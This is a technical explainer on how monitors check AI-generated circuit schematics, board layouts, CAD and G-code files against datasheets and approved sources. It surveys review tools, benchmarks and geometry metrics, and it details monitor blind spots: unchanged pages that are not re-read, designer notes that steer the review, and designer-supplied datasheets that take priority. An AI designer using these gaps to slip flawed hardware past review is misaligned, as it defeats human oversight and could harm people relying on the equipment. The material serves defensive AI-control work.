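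The loop lets a monitor test a suspicion by deleting the suspected components from a copy of the netlist and simulating the copy. If the output returns to its specification and nothing else stops working, the components probably did not belong there. If the circuit fails, they may have had a purpose that the monitor missed.

Ghimire and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 1.4% for SPICED+, but they don't specify whether the rate is per circuit or per net. If it is per net, SPICED+ would wrongly flag about 14 nets in a clean circuit with 1,000 nets.

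Ghimire and colleagues add that large designs, such as some analog-to-digital converters, may have to be split into modules before the model can process them. The monitor then also has to check the nets that connect the modules, as it does when it reads a schematic block by block.

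## Automated schematic review against datasheets

A language model may be unable to tell from the regulator's netlist alone whether R1 has the right value. The netlist gives R1's resistance, but the output voltage also depends on the chip's internal reference voltage, Vref, which the manufacturer publishes in the datasheet.

### What the datasheet adds

The datasheet for this regulator gives Vref as 0.8 V. With R2 at 10 kΩ, an R1 of 31.6 kΩ produces the intended 3.328 V. If R1 is 52.3 kΩ instead, the output is

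Vout = 0.8 × (1 + 52.3/10) = 4.984 V

Both are standard resistor values, and both circuits work, but a 5 V supply could destroy chips built for 3.3 V.

A datasheet normally gives a range for Vref as well. If that range is 0.792 to 0.808 V and the resistors are accurate to 1%, the correct circuit could produce anything from 3.25 to 3.41 V. A monitor should compare this range with the permitted one, which is 3.135 to 3.465 V for a 3.3 V supply with a 5% tolerance. If it checks for exactly 3.3 V, it will raise a false alarm over 3.328 V.

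The monitor also needs the datasheet for the exact part. Chip makers often sell versions of a regulator that differ only in their reference voltage. A monitor using the datasheet for a 0.6 V version would calculate an output of 2.50 V for the correct board and reject it.

### Why an electrical rule check passes both

Each pin on a schematic symbol has an electrical type, such as input, output or passive. An electrical rule check looks for unconnected pins and for combinations that can't be right, such as two outputs on one net. It ignores resistor values, so it can't catch a wrong value on the feedback net, which has two passive pins and one input whichever resistor the designer chose.

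In a similar example from *DRCY* (Dumont, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), the check can confirm that a microcontroller's reset pin is connected, but not that it is connected to the reset circuit in the datasheet.

Simulation can test more than an electrical rule check does. *HWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models design board schematics, follows its electrical rule check with a SPICE simulation and requires the values at key nodes to stay within set limits. That would catch the 52.3 kΩ resistor if the simulation included a working model of the regulator and someone had set a limit for that supply. Companies can also buy stricter rule-based checkers, such as Siemens' *HyperLynx Schematic Analysis*, which inspects every net using a library of part models.

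### How DRCY reviews a schematic

DRCY is a commercial review system from AllSpice, where Dumont and colleagues work. AllSpice's platform stores hardware designs and hosts their reviews. When an engineer submits a schematic, DRCY compares it with the datasheets and posts comments alongside those of the human reviewers.

The platform first converts the design files to JSON, a format that mostly helped the models in Srinivasan and Turnbull's PCB-QA. DRCY adds the nets, and a language model then sorts the components on each page into functional groups. The regulator, its two resistors and the capacitors around it would form one group.

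Next, DRCY looks for each part's datasheet in the customer's library or through the distributor DigiKey. A model uses the table of contents or page thumbnails to choose the pages with pin descriptions, electrical specifications and example circuits. Another model condenses those pages into a structured summary.

A critic model scores the summary out of ten. Coverage of pin functions counts for 40% of the score, completeness of features for 25%, application information for 20% and typical circuits for 15%. If the score is too low, DRCY tries another source. It allows up to five attempts and keeps the best one.

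These criteria mainly reward coverage, and Dumont and colleagues describe no separate check that the copied numbers are correct. The regulator's result depends on one of those numbers, Vref. DRCY also uses a weaker model for the extraction, to save money, and a stronger one for the review. A second model could read Vref from the original page, and software could compare the two readings.

Several copies of the review model then examine each group separately. Each copy receives the schematic, the datasheet summaries and a checklist, and gives a verdict on every pin. Another model merges their findings into a consensus. Finally, DRCY combines findings with a common cause, so a swapped pair of pins produces one comment instead of several. Reviewing a typical ten-page schematic with 50 to 100 different components takes less than 20 minutes.

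AllSpice's *Using AI in schematic design reviews* describes a case much like R1. A regulator was labelled 1.8 V, but its resistors set a different output. DRCY took the feedback voltage from the datasheet, calculated the output, reported the mismatch and suggested another standard resistor. In another case, from Dumont's *Under the hood*, DRCY found 310 nF of capacitance where the datasheet specified 10 µF. The company chose these examples, so they show that DRCY can catch such errors but not how often it does.

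### Results from the vendor

The DRCY paper reports no detection rate or false-alarm rate. AllSpice's *How hardware engineering teams evaluate DRCY* (September 2026) gives some figures from a two-week trial at an American maker of defence electronics. The trial covered 11 design reviews, with schematics of up to 150 pages, and engineers planted errors in some DDR5 memory circuits. According to AllSpice, DRCY flagged 26 issues, found four real ones that human reviewers had missed, and caught all the planted errors.

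AllSpice doesn't give the number of planted errors, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. A reviewer with a 75% chance of catching each error would find all of them 24% of the time if there were five, but 0.3% of the time if there were 20. One engineer in the trial said DRCY caught "a lot of" the errors planted in the first schematic, so it seems to have missed some.

The account doesn't give the number of false alarms among the 26 issues either. It does mention that DRCY sometimes erred by flagging parts that the designers had deliberately left off certain versions of a board, or by retrieving the datasheet for the wrong variant of a component.

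This is still the closest published result to a test on deliberate flaws in board schematics. But the engineers designed the errors to resemble ordinary implementation problems, and someone trying to hide a flaw might choose a different kind of error.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models as reviewers of chip code and found that they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. The models looked safer when tested on artificial errors than on real ones. Having a model reason before giving its verdict, instead of afterwards, prevented many of the false rejections. Some of the correct verdicts rested on false claims, so a monitor's reasons need checking too. For R1, the monitor should report the value of Vref, the datasheet page it came from and the calculation.

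### What the review leaves unread

When DRCY reviews a revision, by default it reads only the pages that changed. This saves time, but if DRCY missed a flaw on a page, it won't check that page again unless the page changes. If one review finds a flaw 70% of the time and misses are independent, three full reviews would find it 97% of the time. An edit can also create a problem with an unchanged page, for example by adding a chip that can't tolerate the voltage of an existing supply. DRCY has a mode that reads every page, and a monitor should use it on the version that goes to the factory.

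DRCY can also miss problems that span functional groups. AllSpice's *DRCY AI Best Practices* says that it analyses groups one at a time and may not focus on important components on another page. Suppose a regulator can supply 500 mA and four groups each draw 150 mA from it. Each group is within the limit, but together they draw 600 mA. A script can catch this by adding up the maximum current of every part on the supply and comparing the total with the regulator's limit.

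DRCY also skips most of a long datasheet, so it may miss a requirement in a footnote, such as a minimum load, on a page that the model didn't choose. Manufacturers often publish corrections in a separate document, and AllSpice's *DRCY FAQs* states that DRCY uses only one document per component. To reduce these gaps, software could search the full datasheet and any correction sheets for the name of each pin in use, then give the matching passages to the reviewer.

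DRCY does not check board layout, so it cannot catch a capacitor that has the right value and connections but is too far from its chip to work properly. Datasheets often include layout advice, but checking a design against it requires the board file, where software can measure distances and track widths.

Some of the review's inputs come from the designer, including notes on the schematic, which AllSpice warns change what DRCY focuses on "for better or worse". A monitor should treat these notes as claims to check, as it should comments in a CadQuery script, and it could repeat the review with the notes removed.

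According to AllSpice's *Component libraries with DRCY*, a datasheet stored with the design takes priority over every other source, and DRCY's detection of wrong datasheets is only "best effort". Engineers need to supply confidential datasheets this way, but when the designer is an AI system under review, the monitor should get its own copy from the manufacturer and flag any difference. Only the reviewers should be able to edit saved instructions and corrections that affect later reviews.

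### When only one review finds the flaw

The separate reviews can disagree about a circuit. DRCY's consensus model assigns higher confidence to findings that several reviews share. If only one review reports a finding, the model checks it against the schematic and datasheets before deciding whether to include it.

The effect depends on how hard the flaw is to find. If each review finds it with probability p, the chance that exactly j of k independent reviews find it is

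C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviews from k. The table gives the results for three reviews. Dumont and colleagues leave the number adjustable.

| Chance per review | None finds it | One finds it | Two or three find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 97.2% |
| 30% | 34.3% | 44.1% | 21.6% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 24.3% | 2.8% |

A flaw that is easy to find almost always appears in at least two reviews. A flaw that each review finds only 30% of the time is twice as likely to appear in one review as in several, so whether it is reported often depends on the consensus model. The overall detection rate for such a flaw would be 66% if the model kept every finding that appeared in only one review, and 22% if it rejected them all, which is lower than the 30% for a single review.

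Keeping every finding also lets more false alarms through. If each of three reviews had a 10% chance of raising a particular false alarm, it would get through 27% of the time. Ordinary code can often settle whether to keep a disputed finding, as it can with R1. When no calculation can settle a finding, the monitor should keep it in a separate list with the reason for rejecting it, so that an engineer can check the list on important designs.

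Agreement between the reviews can also be misleading. The reviews and the consensus model all work from the same datasheet summary, so if it has the wrong Vref, they may all reach the same wrong answer. A useful second opinion needs a fresh reading of the datasheet, and preferably a different model.

### Fixed rules in PCBSchemaGen

*PCBSchemaGen* (Zou, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write circuit schematics as Python programs with SKiDL. A verifier written in ordinary code tests each schematic with five layers of fixed rules and reports errors by pin. The model can then revise its program up to three times.

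The table lists the layers in order of priority, with a fault that each one caught.

| Layer | What it checks | Fault caught |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | Power reaches the pins that need it, and supplies are separate from ground | A regulator's enable pin had no source of voltage |
| Power | Safety and wiring rules for power circuits | A transistor's separate sensing pin was joined to power ground |
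| Pin roles | The pins on each net have compatible functions | The two outputs of a gate driver were swapped |
| Templates | Each type of chip has the supporting parts it needs | A current-sensing amplifier lacked its input filter capacitor |
| Topology | The circuit contains the expected pattern | A converter's inductor was connected to the wrong supply |

Datasheet information can help catch wiring errors that a basic electrical rule check misses. For example, a gate driver chip has separate outputs for two transistors, an upper one connected to the high-voltage supply and a lower one connected to ground. A basic check accepts either output as a valid signal for either transistor. Zou and colleagues give each pin one of 32 roles based on the component's datasheet, so their software can detect when the output for the upper transistor is connected to the lower one. After receiving the software's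 error message, the model corrected the connections.

The topology layer searches a circuit for known patterns using VF2, the graph-matching algorithm that Ma and colleagues used on SPICE netlists. Its library has five patterns, including a half-bridge (two transistors in series, with the output between them) and one type of switching regulator.

GPT-5.4's designs passed the verifier in 94.0% of attempts at 62 expert-written tasks and 79.3% of attempts at 165 tasks based on open-source schematics. These figures mainly measure how well the model designs circuits.

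To test the verifier, an independent engineer judged 300 designs without knowing its verdicts. The engineer rejected 10 of the 150 designs the verifier had accepted (6.7%) and accepted 4 of the 150 it had rejected (2.7%). Only one engineer judged the designs, but this is much stronger evidence than any published for DRCY.

An electrical rule check alone passed 98.3% of designs for the easy tasks, while the full verifier passed 88.1%. On the medium and hard tasks, the rule check passed 84.9% and the full verifier 72.4%. Out of every 100 designs, then, the verifier's extra layers rejected about 10 to 13 that the rule check alone would have passed.

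Of more than 12,000 failed attempts on the open-source tasks, the verifier attributed at most 0.2% to the power layer and almost none to the topology layer, partly because it reports only the highest-priority layer that fails. These results therefore give little evidence of how well the two specialised layers work on ordinary boards.

### What rules cover and what they miss

The regulator with the 52.3 kΩ resistor would probably pass all five layers. Its feedback pin is connected, the pin roles are compatible and the necessary parts are present. As Zou and colleagues describe them, none of the layers calculates the output voltage. They state that the verifier checks a circuit's structure, not its electrical behaviour.

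A rule to check the output voltage would be easy to write, but finding the right values to put into it can be harder. If the designer made R1 from 30 kΩ and 1.6 kΩ resistors in series, a rule written for a single resistor might use only the larger one and calculate 3.2 V. A language model can recognise the pair as one resistance and pass the total to the rule.

Fixed rules are better for requirements that apply to many pins, such as power connections and required capacitors, because software can check every pin and give the same answer each time. They are worse for unusual circuits, conditions that a datasheet describes only in prose, and anything nobody wrote a rule for. Strict rules can also reject good designs. Three of the verifier's four false rejections came from its electrical rule check.

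The rules also depend on the datasheet being read correctly. Zou and colleagues used a language model to assign the pin roles and write the constraints. On a sample of 482 pins, its F1 scores were 0.91 for roles and 0.86 for constraints. After automatic checks and human corrections, the scores rose to 0.99 and 0.98. An engineer can correct a rule once and reuse it on every board with that chip, whereas DRCY keeps its datasheet summaries for only seven days.

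A designer that receives the verifier's messages can keep revising until its circuit passes, so most of the remaining faults will be ones the rules don't cover. Zou and colleagues plan to keep some templates out of that feedback and use them for spot checks. A monitor should do the same with some of its tests.

### Letting the model read and the code compare

*LLM-Driven, Datasheet-Aware Automated Hardware Compatibility Verification* (Qiao and Dick, 2026) describes DEVICES, a system that combines the two approaches. The system works from datasheets and a written description of which parts connect. For each type of connection, a fixed list specifies which properties to find and how to compare them. A language model retrieves the properties and writes a short Python program that compares them. *LLM-ADAM* treats printer manuals in a similar way.

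DEVICES reached 97.5% accuracy on seven designs with 34 datasheets. When Qiao and Dick instead gave GPT-5.4 five complete datasheets, about 223,000 tokens, it left out several necessary properties even though the prompt listed them. It omitted properties more often when given more datasheets. These omissions support DRCY's practice of selecting pages, provided that software checks the selected pages against a list of required facts and reports any that are missing.

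DEVICES couldn't check R1, because it runs before the schematic exists. It also reads only text and leaves out switching regulators, whose efficiency usually appears in graphs. But its division of labour suits the regulator well. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for chips, in which the model chooses what to analyse and fixed software determines whether a claim is valid.

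DEVICES also checks each supply against all the parts that share it. If R1 is 52.3 kΩ and the schematic labels the supply "+5V", the calculated voltage matches the label, so the fault shows up only in the datasheets of the other chips on that supply. The monitor should compare the calculated voltage with those chips' recommended operating ranges, not their absolute maximum ratings. A chip with a recommended range of 3.0 to 3.6 V and an absolute maximum of 4.0 V may survive at 3.8 V, but its manufacturer doesn't guarantee that it will work.

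## Checking that two files describe the same design

A monitor can approve a CadQuery script while the factory receives a STEP file that doesn't match it. The same mismatch can occur between a schematic and a board layout, or between a solid model and the G-code.

### Regenerating the manufacturing file

The simplest remedy is to ignore the manufacturing file that came with the design and make a new one from the approved source, using software that the designer can't alter. For the plate, the monitor's software runs the script in isolation, exports a STEP file and sends that file to the factory. For a finished board layout, one KiCad command writes the Gerber files, which describe the copper on each layer:

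```
kicad-cli pcb export gerbers board.kicad_pcb
```

*CAD-bench* accepts designs in two ways. A model can submit code, which the benchmark's software runs to export the shape, or an agent can submit a finished STEP file. A monitor can measure a submitted STEP file, but it can't assume that the script it read produced that file.

The approved source has to include everything that affects the output, such as linked files and library versions. For a 3D print, He and colleagues point out that the G-code depends on the slicer and its settings as well as on the 3D model. A settings profile that makes the interior sparser would weaken the part even if the mesh stayed the same, so the monitor should approve the profile too.

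Regeneration also depends on the conversion software. With GlitchFinder, He and colleagues found differences in how two popular slicers, Cura and PrusaSlicer, slice the same model. They also found that mesh-repair programs sometimes added new errors. A monitor could run two unrelated slicers and compare the resulting shapes, since the same fault is unlikely to appear in both.

If the factory already has a file, the monitor can first compare it byte by byte with the regenerated one. Identical files describe the same design, but files that differ may do so too, because a STEP header contains the time of export and another version of the geometry kernel may number the entities differently. After approving the final file, the monitor can record its hash, a short value calculated from the contents, and the factory can check that its copy has the same hash before production starts.

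Regeneration isn't always possible. A schematic doesn't specify where the copper goes, a supplier may keep its CAD files private, and many machine shops write their own milling programs. In those cases, software has to compare the files.

### Comparing two solids

The wide bore barely lowers IoU, the overlap score used for rebuilt parts. The flawed plate still scores 0.9998 against the correct one. A 20 mm bore drilled 1 mm out of position would only lower the score to 0.996.

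*DrawScore* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why overlap is so insensitive to small features. If an error shrinks in every direction by a factor of t, its effect on the overlap score shrinks by a factor of t³. A missing blind hole half as wide and half as deep as another therefore affects the score only an eighth as much.

Their alternative compares the lines, including hidden ones, in three standard engineering views and keeps the lowest of the three scores. As an error gets smaller, its effect on this score shrinks only in proportion to its size. AI agents made 1,007 parts with an IoU of at least 0.95, and 190 of these had a line score below 0.95. Of the 827 parts with a line score of at least 0.95, only 10 had an IoU below 0.95. Some of this difference probably arises because 0.95 is a stricter standard for the line score than for IoU, but the parts with low line scores that the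 researchers inspected did contain local errors.

The line score works well for finding a missing slot or a misplaced hole, but not for checking the bearing seat, because its tolerance is 0.5% of the part's diagonal, or 0.7 mm for the plate. The wide bore would lower the line score by about 0.0001, less than the 0.0002 it takes off the overlap score.

The Hausdorff distance avoids averaging. For each point on one surface, software finds the nearest point on the other surface, and the Hausdorff distance is the largest gap it finds in either direction:

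H = max( max d(a, B), max d(b, A) )

Here A and B are the two surfaces, a and b are points on them, and d is the distance from a point to the nearest part of the other surface. For the two plates, H is 0.025 mm, the difference between the radii. The size of the rest of the plate does not affect H.

Many programs only estimate this distance, by comparing points sampled from the two surfaces. *TraceCAD* (2026), for example, samples 2,048 points from each. On the plate that is one point for every 11 mm², and a rough calculation suggests that two random samples of the same plate would appear to be about 5 mm apart. A better method measures from each sampled point to the exact surface of the other solid. About 55 of the 2,048 points would lie on the wall of the bore, and each would be 0.025 mm from the other solid's surface.

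Some programs rescale or align the two shapes before comparing them, which can hide errors of size and position. *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026) describes a part by GPT-6 Astra that was about 3.9 times too large but still had a mean IoU of 0.9915 across seven rendered views, presumably because the renderer scaled each part to fill the picture. The error did show up in the Hausdorff distance, which was 64 mm. An export and its source should already share units and coordinates, so a monitor should compare them without rescaling or aligning them.

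A threshold from one study is also hard to reuse in another. *CAD-WAM* (2026) warns that papers scale shapes differently and sample different numbers of points, so their scores aren't comparable.

Neither measure tells a reviewer where the difference is. A gap of 0.025 mm would be harmless on the plate's outer edge but not in its bearing seat. Subtracting each solid from the other is more informative:

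```python
missing = approved.cut(received)
extra = received.cut(approved)
```

For the plate, `missing` is a ring around the bore, 0.025 mm thick and 10 mm tall, and `extra` is empty. The monitor can then measure the bore, and the geometry kernel returns diameters of 20.00 and 20.05 mm. Subtraction can fail when two surfaces almost coincide, so the monitor should also compare the full lists of cylinders.

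### Following the copper

For a circuit board, layout-versus-schematic software compares the connections in the layout with those in the schematic. It starts at one pad and follows the connected tracks, copper areas and vias (plated holes between layers) to every pad they reach. Each group of pads should match exactly one net in the schematic.

The regulator's schematic puts R1, R2 and the feedback pin on one net. If the track to R2 stops slightly short, that net's copper splits into two unconnected groups, one containing only R2's pad. The regulator's output then falls to 0.8 V, as it does when R2 is left off the board. If one group contains copper from two nets, the board has a short circuit.

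KiCad stores a net name with each pad and track, but a pad can have the right net name without any copper reaching it, so software has to trace the copper to check that the pad is connected. KiCad's design rule check does this, and with `--schematic-parity` it also compares the board with the schematic.

A board can have the right connections and still work badly. A copper track 100 mm long, 0.15 mm wide and 0.035 mm thick has a resistance of about 0.33 Ω. At 500 mA it loses 0.16 V, so a chip that the regulator supplies through this track receives 3.16 V, just above the lower limit of 3.135 V. A track 1 mm wide would lose about 0.025 V. To find this kind of fault, software has to calculate the resistance from the layout and include it in a simulation.

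### How EDA Bench tests a finished board

*EDA Bench*, published in 2026, combines these checks. It gives AI agents 35 tasks based on open-source hardware, from small connector boards to large computer carriers, and requires them to produce complete KiCad projects. The grading software reads the pads, nets and routed copper from the finished layout and runs KiCad's electrical and design rule checks. It then matches the board's external connectors to a list of what each pin should do. Finally, it simulates the board in ngspice, including the stray electrical effects of the tracks, and measures the response to test signals at the connectors. A severe fault, such as a short, limits the total score whatever the other results.

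In May 2026, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort produced a readable project for all 35 tasks but scored only 2.8% overall. At the highest effort, it produced readable projects for only 21 tasks but scored 4.6%, the best score. Many of these boards had connectors in place with plausible labels, but the pads weren't connected to anything, one net was split into separate pieces of copper, or pins were swapped. Newer models may do much better, and the results are weak evidence about monitors.

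In tests, the grading software gave all 35 boards designed by people a score of 1.0. It gave no more than 0.15 to a broken version of each board, usually made by removing the working circuitry. The software also passed its validation on another 162 altered boards, with faults such as unrouted nets, isolated pads and signals tied to ground. Renaming the connectors on a USB board did not change its score, which is correct because the change is harmless.

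Most of those faults were large. The researchers had also written tests for swapped connector pins and for chips cut off from their power supply, but had not finished validating them. The simulation uses generic chip models, so, like the one in *HWE-Bench*, it may miss a wrong value for R1.

*EDA Bench* deliberately ignores how a board works inside if its external behaviour is right. This is fair to a designer who solves the task in a new way, but a monitor that used the same test would miss an added circuit that doesn't affect the tested signals. Comparing the board's components and nets with the approved schematic would reveal the extra parts.

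### How AMSchem redraws a netlist

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AMSchem*, describe a system that draws a new schematic from the netlist, so that a reviewer can see the circuit the netlist actually contains. It works in three stages:

1. Ordinary code searches the netlist for 18 common building blocks, using a method similar to the graph isomorphism test for SPICE files. Each block comes with instructions for how engineers usually draw it, and a language model combines these into a plan without coordinates.
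2. The model turns the plan into symbols, wires and labels at exact positions. Each item carries the identifier of the netlist entry it represents, so ordinary code can work out the connections in the drawing and compare them with the netlist. The code also looks for wires that touch by accident or run through a symbol. The model repairs any errors, and the code checks the whole drawing again.
3. A vision model examines close-ups of areas that are likely to be hard to read, along with the matching part of the netlist. It can propose moving wires and labels, but the system accepts a change only if the drawing still passes the checks from the second stage.

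Shi, Wang and colleagues tested the system on 40 analog and mixed-signal circuits. A drawing counted as valid only if its connections matched the netlist and it met the other drawing rules. The table gives the percentage of valid drawings, with the totals calculated from the paper's results for each level of difficulty.

| Model | Drawn in one attempt | AMSchem | AMSchem, 20 or more devices |
|---|---|---|---|
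| GPT-5.5 | 32.5 | 85.0 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.5 | 90.0 | 71.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.0 | 42.5 | 14.3 |

The paper's conclusion reports the rise from 32.5% to 85.0% for all three models, but those are GPT-5.5's scores. Only seven circuits had 20 or more devices, so the last column is a rough guide at best. Many circuit boards have even more devices.

The ordinary code in the second stage accounts for most of the improvement. With GPT-5.5, the plan alone left the share of valid drawings at 32.5%. Adding the checks and repairs raised it to 80.0%, and the vision model added the last five percentage points while using half of all the tokens. An invalid drawing is not very dangerous for a monitor, because the software detects the failure and can withhold the drawing.

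The researchers also used the drawings to find design errors. They took 24 tasks from AnalogCoder, a system in which language models design analog circuits, and ran them with five models. AnalogCoder solved 107 of the 120 cases. For each of the other 13, AMSchem drew the failed circuit, a visual critic looked for the fault, and the original model revised the netlist. All 13 circuits worked within four rounds.

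One circuit was a mixer, which combines two signals to produce their sum and difference frequencies. The critic found that two transistors were connected to the wrong outputs. After the model swapped the connections, the two wanted signals rose from about 0.02 and 0.01 mV to more than 50 mV each.

This is encouraging for a monitor that reads netlists, but the test was easier than monitoring because AnalogCoder's checker had already shown that each circuit was faulty. The paper also doesn't report a run that gave the critic only the netlist, so it's unclear how much the drawing helped.

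### A logic prover for G-code

*Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* proposes testing a milling program against geometry from STEP files. Its prover comes from a companion paper, *Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs* (Lee, 2026). Programmers use separation logic to prove that two parts of a program never use the same memory. Lee treats the space inside the machine the same way, so a collision means that two objects occupy the same place.

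The software divides the workspace into a grid and marks each cell as tool, stock (the metal to be cut), environment (clamps and other fixed objects) or empty. OpenCASCADE supplies the shapes from the STEP files. For each command, the software works out every cell the cutter could enter:

V = path ⊕ tool ⊕ margin

The symbol ⊕ means adding every point in one set to every point in the other, which thickens the path by the size of the tool and then by a safety margin. A cutting move, `G1`, passes if V contains no environment cells. A rapid move, `G0`, must also avoid the stock. Machines can take different routes during a rapid move, so the software treats the whole box between the start and end points as the path.

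Suppose a clamp begins at X30 and a cutter with a 5 mm radius moves towards it with a 2 mm margin. A move to X20 passes because the cutter and margin reach only X27, but a move to X24 fails because they reach X31. The language model then receives the line number and the box where the collision occurs, and rewrites that part of the program.

Such a proof doesn't show that the program makes the part in the STEP file. Lee's rules allow the cutter to remove any of the stock, and the final condition specifies only where the tool ends up, not what metal remains. A program would pass even if it cut the bore at 20.05 mm or never cut it.

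The prover could check the shape if it also required the remaining stock to fill the same cells as the finished part. But the plate would have to be divided into roughly six billion cells to make them small enough to tell the two bores apart. It is easier to calculate the bore's diameter from the path and the cutter, and use a cutting simulation like *MillBill*'s for the rest of the shape.

The rules in the two papers cover `G0` and `G1`, so software would have to split the plate's circular `G3` cut into short straight moves. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* describes its experimental validation as ongoing and reports no test results.

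### When every file agrees

Two files can match and still share a flaw, as they do when R1 is wrong in the schematic, so a match does not show that the design works. Mechanical designs in *CAD-bench* were often valid but worked poorly. Agents produced a valid solid in 96.9% of their attempts at a right-angle gearbox, but the gearboxes averaged only 4.0% on the full functional score.

Agreement between two files is stronger evidence of a correct design when the files were produced independently. If one AI system misreads a dimension in the specification and writes both a script and a drawing, the same error will appear in each. Another model, or an engineer, could work out the critical dimensions from the specification without seeing the first design. A match would then be some evidence that the dimensions are right, although both could have misread an ambiguous specification in the same way.

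A mismatch doesn't show which file is wrong. If the script gives the bore as 20.01 mm and the STEP file gives 20.05 mm, the monitor needs the 20.021 mm limit to tell which file to reject.
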